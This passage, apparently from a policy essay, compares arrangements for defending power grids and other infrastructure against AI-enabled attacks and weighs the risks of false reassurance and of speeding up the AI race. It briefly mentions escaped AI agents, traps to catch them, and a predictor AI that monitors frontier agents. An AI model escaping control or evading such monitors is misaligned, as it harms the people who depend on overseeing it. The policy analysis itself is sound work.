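Jackson bases his argument for this approach on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents will happen despite every safety device. AI agents make such systems more complex and leave people less time to react. Jackson concludes that what matters for a country is how much of AI's benefit remains after the damage, and that a resilient country could overtake one that developed advanced AI first.

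If he is right, governments have a selfish reason to harden their own grids, and they will underspend less than the public-goods argument suggests. But a poor country may see the benefit and still lack the money. Hardening is also slow, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure because utilities rarely patch old equipment. Manual switches do not depend on patches, so that argument is less worrying for blackouts than for data theft, though a blackout lasting weeks would still kill people.

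### How the alternatives compare

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that each arrangement has the money to work properly.

| Arrangement | Speed | Reach | Trust between rivals | Need for frontier access | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agencies | Days | The country and its allies | Low | High for closed models | High, because the same governments also attack |
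| Company programmes | Days for those admitted | Organisations that the company selects | Low | The company already has it | Medium, because companies hold many unrepaired flaws |
| Emergency response teams | Hours where a team exists | Wide, except in poor countries | Medium | Low | Low |
| Inspectorate | Weeks or months | Countries that admit it | Fairly high if the rules are equal | High, but for testing only | Low |
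| Threatened sabotage | Hours to months | Large projects in rival states | None | Low, though it needs spies and attack tools | Very high |
| Hardening society | Years to build, then immediate | Wherever somebody pays | Not needed | Low | Very low |
| Defence body | Years to found, then hours for a warning | Members, and anyone it warns | Possibly high, but nobody has tried it | High for part of its work | High if it holds weights or attack tools |

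For the power grids, emergency teams and manual controls would provide most of the benefit, and the companies' models would speed up repairs. Together, these measures would still miss utilities that no company has selected and no ally has warned. A defence body could buy access to strong models for those utilities and pay people to install the fixes, without needing weapons or its own model weights.

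The case for the body is stronger when the danger comes from a closed model or an agent that nobody has identified. American and Chinese officials would then need evidence they could both accept, which no national agency or company can easily supply. An inspectorate could supply it if it also had the right to investigate incidents. The case for a separate defence body therefore depends mostly on whether defenders need new tools that companies have no commercial reason to build, such as traps for escaped agents.

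### Would it give false reassurance?

A government that pays for a defence body may feel that it has dealt with the problem. Developers might take less care, or ministers might drop a rule that the industry dislikes. Let *s* be the share of attacks that the body stops. If other people's carelessness raises the number of attacks, the body does no good on balance once the increase reaches:

**break-even increase in attacks = s / (1 − s)**

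If a body stops 20% of attacks but attacks rise by 25%, as many succeed as before. For a body that stops half of them, attacks would have to double to cancel the benefit. The worst combination is therefore a weak body that everyone believes in, because that confidence can lead to more attacks while the body stops few of them.

Economists have long debated whether people respond like this. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers with seat belts and other safety equipment take more risks, which cancels the benefit. Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect. But drivers have a strong reason to stay careful, because they get hurt when they crash. A developer loses much less if its open-weight model blacks out a foreign city, so its caution depends more on rules, and false reassurance would weaken those rules.

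The power-grid case shows how much harm that could do, since a test before publication might have prevented everything that followed. For this reason, Bengio put regulation first in 2023 and called the laboratories a Plan B. The founding treaty could require members to keep testing models before release, and the body could regularly publish how many substations remain unrepaired. Every other arrangement here can also reassure people falsely. For example, a company that wants to release its next model could cite a billion dollars for defenders as an argument for releasing it.

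### Would it speed up the race?

If the body trained frontier models, it would be one more developer competing for chips and researchers, and its discoveries could leak to the others. How much risk an extra developer adds depends on how many are already racing. If each has an independent 20% chance of making a dangerous breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one of five developers succeeds is 67%, and a sixth raises it to 74%. With two developers the chance is 36%, and a third raises it to 49%.

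The objection would become stronger if other policies worked. If the United States and China agreed to halt dangerous AI advances, as Scher and colleagues propose, a defence body that kept training models would give them an obvious reason to break the agreement. The body's members could make it stop training too, and have it rely on the models that existed when the halt began.

Rivals might also see the body as an attempt at dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would respond if the American government openly set out to build superintelligence at a site that satellites could easily observe. They mention an international "CERN for AI" only as a less popular version of the same strategy, but their reasoning would apply to any laboratory that one great power had not joined. Bengio's original coalition of democracies would have had this problem, whatever its laboratories promised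 about military advantage.

A body that only tests other developers' models adds no competitor to the AI race, though it could help existing developers if it shared the details of its tests. Bengio's Scientist AI is harder to separate from the race, since it would have to predict about as well as the frontier agents it monitors. Companies sell agents, so a predictor without goals might tempt them less, but a company that obtained one could build an agent around it.
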